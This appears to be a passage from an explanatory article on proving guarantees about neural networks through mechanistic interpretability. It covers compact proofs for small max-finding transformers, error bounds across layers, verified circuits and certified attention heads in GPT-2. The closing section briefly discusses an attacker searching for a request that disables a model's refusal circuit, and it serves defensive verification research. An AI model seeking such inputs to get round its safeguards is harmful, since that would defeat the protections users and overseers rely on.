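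More knowledge about the network can lower the limit. If 200 of the 400 weights are negative, the worst case falls to 10, on an input that activates all the negative ones and none of the others. If the researcher can also prove that no input activates more than 50 of those 200 at once, the worst case falls to 2.5 and the conclusion holds again. The researcher also has to prove that the activations stay between 0 and 1, because a ReLU has no upper limit. In a deep network, that means working out the possible range of every activation, layer by layer from the inputs.

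### Proving that a network finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a network makes proofs about its performance shorter. They trained 151 small transformers to name the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one attention head, no MLP layer and no normalisation. On average, they are right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

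All of them use the same method. The head gives each number n about 3.4 times as much attention as n − 1, then copies what it attends to, so the network usually outputs the largest number. Other routes through the network contribute little.

Each proof combines a program with a mathematical argument. The program calculates a lower bound on the network's accuracy from its weights, and the argument shows that this bound is valid whatever the weights are. So after editing a network, a researcher would only have to run the program again. Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

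| What the proof uses | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it runs the network on every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| The head averages what it copies | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also, attention depends on the size of a number | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Also, one simple pattern accounts for most of the attention scores | 2 million | 31.6% |

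The second proof works because a mixture of smaller numbers can't damage an average more than repeated copies of the most damaging one. The program therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last (where the network gives its answer) and one other. This takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input. The third proof also groups all sufficiently small numbers into one case. The last proof needs fewer operations to check the attention scores, but the total hardly changes because checking what the head copies takes as many as before.

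The difference between 70.2% and 34.9% comes from how the proof handles contributions that depend on the same quantity. Suppose one route adds y to an output and another subtracts y, where y is between 0 and 10. The total is always 0. Taking the worst case for each route separately gives 0 for the first (y = 0) and −10 for the second (y = 10), for a total of −10, which can never occur. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by moving the average effect of y from one term into the other before taking the worst cases.

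The line-break feature whose two position inputs cancel would cause the same difficulty. A researcher can ignore unanalysed parts that are weak, but if two strong parts cancel, the researcher must know this to set a useful limit on their combined effect.

Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a "pessimal ablation", which gives the unexplained parts whatever values do the most harm. A more accurate explanation leaves less to ablate. Among proofs of the same type, the limits were tighter for networks whose attention scores were closer to the simple pattern. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore uses these proofs to grade explanations, taking a tight limit as evidence of accuracy and a short proof as evidence of simplicity.

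### How small errors compound

The main obstacle arises when a proof has to combine several approximations. The table of attention scores is a product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix, which left four remainders that look like noise. In one network they examined closely, the product of these remainders changes the difference between any two attention scores by less than 1.85. The scores for neighbouring numbers differ by about 7, so the remainders hardly matter.

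The shortest proofs can't afford to multiply the matrices, so they have to limit the product in some cheaper way:

| Method | Limit on the change |
|---|---|
| Multiply all four remainders | 1.85 |
| Multiply only some of them | 5.67 |
| Multiply the most that each can stretch any input | 43 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the four | 2,732 |

The third method gives 43 because the remainders can stretch an input by at most about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4 times. They would have their full effect only if each matrix received its input in exactly the direction it stretches most. Matrices that look random don't line up this way, but a proof has to allow for it unless it shows why they can't. Gross and colleagues speculate that in many cases there is no short way to show this.

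In a 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 40), Gross explained that multiplying matrices is feasible even in large networks, but the non-linear steps between them are difficult because a proof has to consider how those steps might interact. Testing every input instead is impractical, since doing so for 20 numbers rather than four would take roughly as much computing as training GPT-4. Gross suggested training networks further to suppress noise that has no function. Interference from circuits that do useful work elsewhere can't simply be suppressed, so he proposed arranging features systematically enough that their overlap is easy to limit.

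### Larger networks and smaller guarantees

Gross and colleagues wrote their proofs by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out how to build a proof from a crosscoder, a dictionary of features trained on the activations of several layers at once. The proof carries the dictionary's errors forward through the network:

error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error in that layer

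K is the largest factor by which the layer can amplify a difference. If K is 3 and every layer adds a new error of 0.1, the limit on the total error is 0.1 after the first layer, then 0.4, 1.3 and 4.0 after the next three. In a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the method gave meaningful limits within a single MLP layer but none for the whole model.

Some of the new error arises where several features feed the same neuron. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of a neuron's input, measured by absolute size. Adding a penalty when training the crosscoder raised this to 60%, and it still reconstructed the activations almost as accurately. Changing how the crosscoder is trained can therefore make it easier to prove things about the explanation, without changing the model.

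Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, obtained complete guarantees for circuits in small image classifiers. They used a verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's output over a continuous range of inputs. To compare a circuit with its network, they joined the two into one network and used the verifier to prove a limit on the difference between their outputs. Their search removes a part only if the proof still succeeds without it.

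They proved two kinds of guarantee, one of which covers every image within a small distance of a chosen image, with the parts outside the circuit set to zero. Circuits from an ordinary search, which tests only sampled images, met this standard in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. Circuits found with proofs always met it and were only slightly larger, but each took 3 to 50 minutes to find, compared with less than a second for the ordinary search.

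The other guarantee is more relevant to hidden cancellers. It requires the circuit's output to stay close to the full network's when the circuit's input is fixed and the parts outside it take any values they would have on some image in the region. Circuits found with zero or mean ablation passed in 33% to 63% of cases, so the excluded parts could often change the result by more than the permitted amount. Finding a circuit that provably met the requirement took up to 90 minutes.

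Pairs of parts whose effects cancel also complicate the search for a small circuit. A search that removes one part at a time keeps both, because removing either one alone breaks the circuit. Hadad and colleagues proved that this can't happen under a stricter guarantee that combines two weaker ones, provided the excluded parts may take any combination of their permitted values. Under that guarantee, adding parts to a valid circuit never makes it invalid, so the search ends with a circuit from which no part or group of parts can be removed.

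For pretrained language models, the guarantees cover much less. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied whether an attention head keeps the same main target when the numbers that represent each token shift slightly. They tested two first-layer heads in GPT-2 small that detect repeated names as part of the indirect-object circuit. With the smallest shift, they certified one head on all 60 prompts and the other on only one. With a shift four times as large, they certified neither head on any prompt. Even the larger shift is only a few percent of the distance to the nearest other token, so the guarantee covers no sentence except the original.

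A head may keep its target even when the proof fails. In the second layer of GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, Zhang and colleagues certified 41.1% of the cases they tested, while a deliberate search for a damaging shift found none in 90.9%. If the certificates are correct, the true share of cases in which the head keeps its target lies between these two figures. Beyond the first layer, the certificates depend on an error estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor, so they are not strict proofs.

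In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) analysed larger language models, including Llama 3.2 1B, but only one layer at a time. They proved a limit on how far a transcoder or sparse autoencoder can depart from the layer it describes when synonyms replace words in a sentence. Such limits matter for reading weights because a connection between transcoder features describes the model only where the transcoder matches it. The gap grew in later layers of GPT-2, and an attack search confirmed that much of this growth was real, not a weakness of the proof. Training one autoencoder with the proof in mind cut the proved limit by about 90%.

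Extending this to a whole model would require the range of activations leaving each block to fit inside the range that the proof assumes for the next block. Ladner and Althoff have not achieved this. For one layer of GPT-2, the assumed range was about five times too small.

### Which claims need a guarantee

Many claims about weights concern ordinary behaviour, so evidence about the average case is enough to support them. If a researcher tests 3,000 randomly chosen texts and finds no failure, the failure rate on such texts is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, however large the network is. This is good evidence for a claim such as "this feature usually promotes line breaks in computer code". Finding a failure that occurs once in ten million texts would take a much larger sample, and the result may not apply to texts of a different kind.

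A proof about all inputs can also guarantee only an average. The lower limit of 95.31% on the number-finding networks' accuracy allows about 787,000 wrong answers, although the true number averages about 13,000. It doesn't identify which inputs fail. Gross pointed out in the interview that these proofs divide the inputs into cases, so a researcher can give more weight to dangerous cases or require no failures at all. The same method still works, but the proven limit may be much worse.

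Requiring no failures makes sense when someone may be looking for one. A researcher who claims that no request can switch off a model's refusal circuit would need a limit on what everything outside the circuit can do, and it would have to hold for every possible request. None of these methods comes close to providing such a limit for a language model in public use. As a compromise, Gross favours proving limits for the parts of a network with a clear structure and estimating the rest by sampling. That could show that 400 small weights almost never add up to 3, but an attacker needs only one input on which they do.
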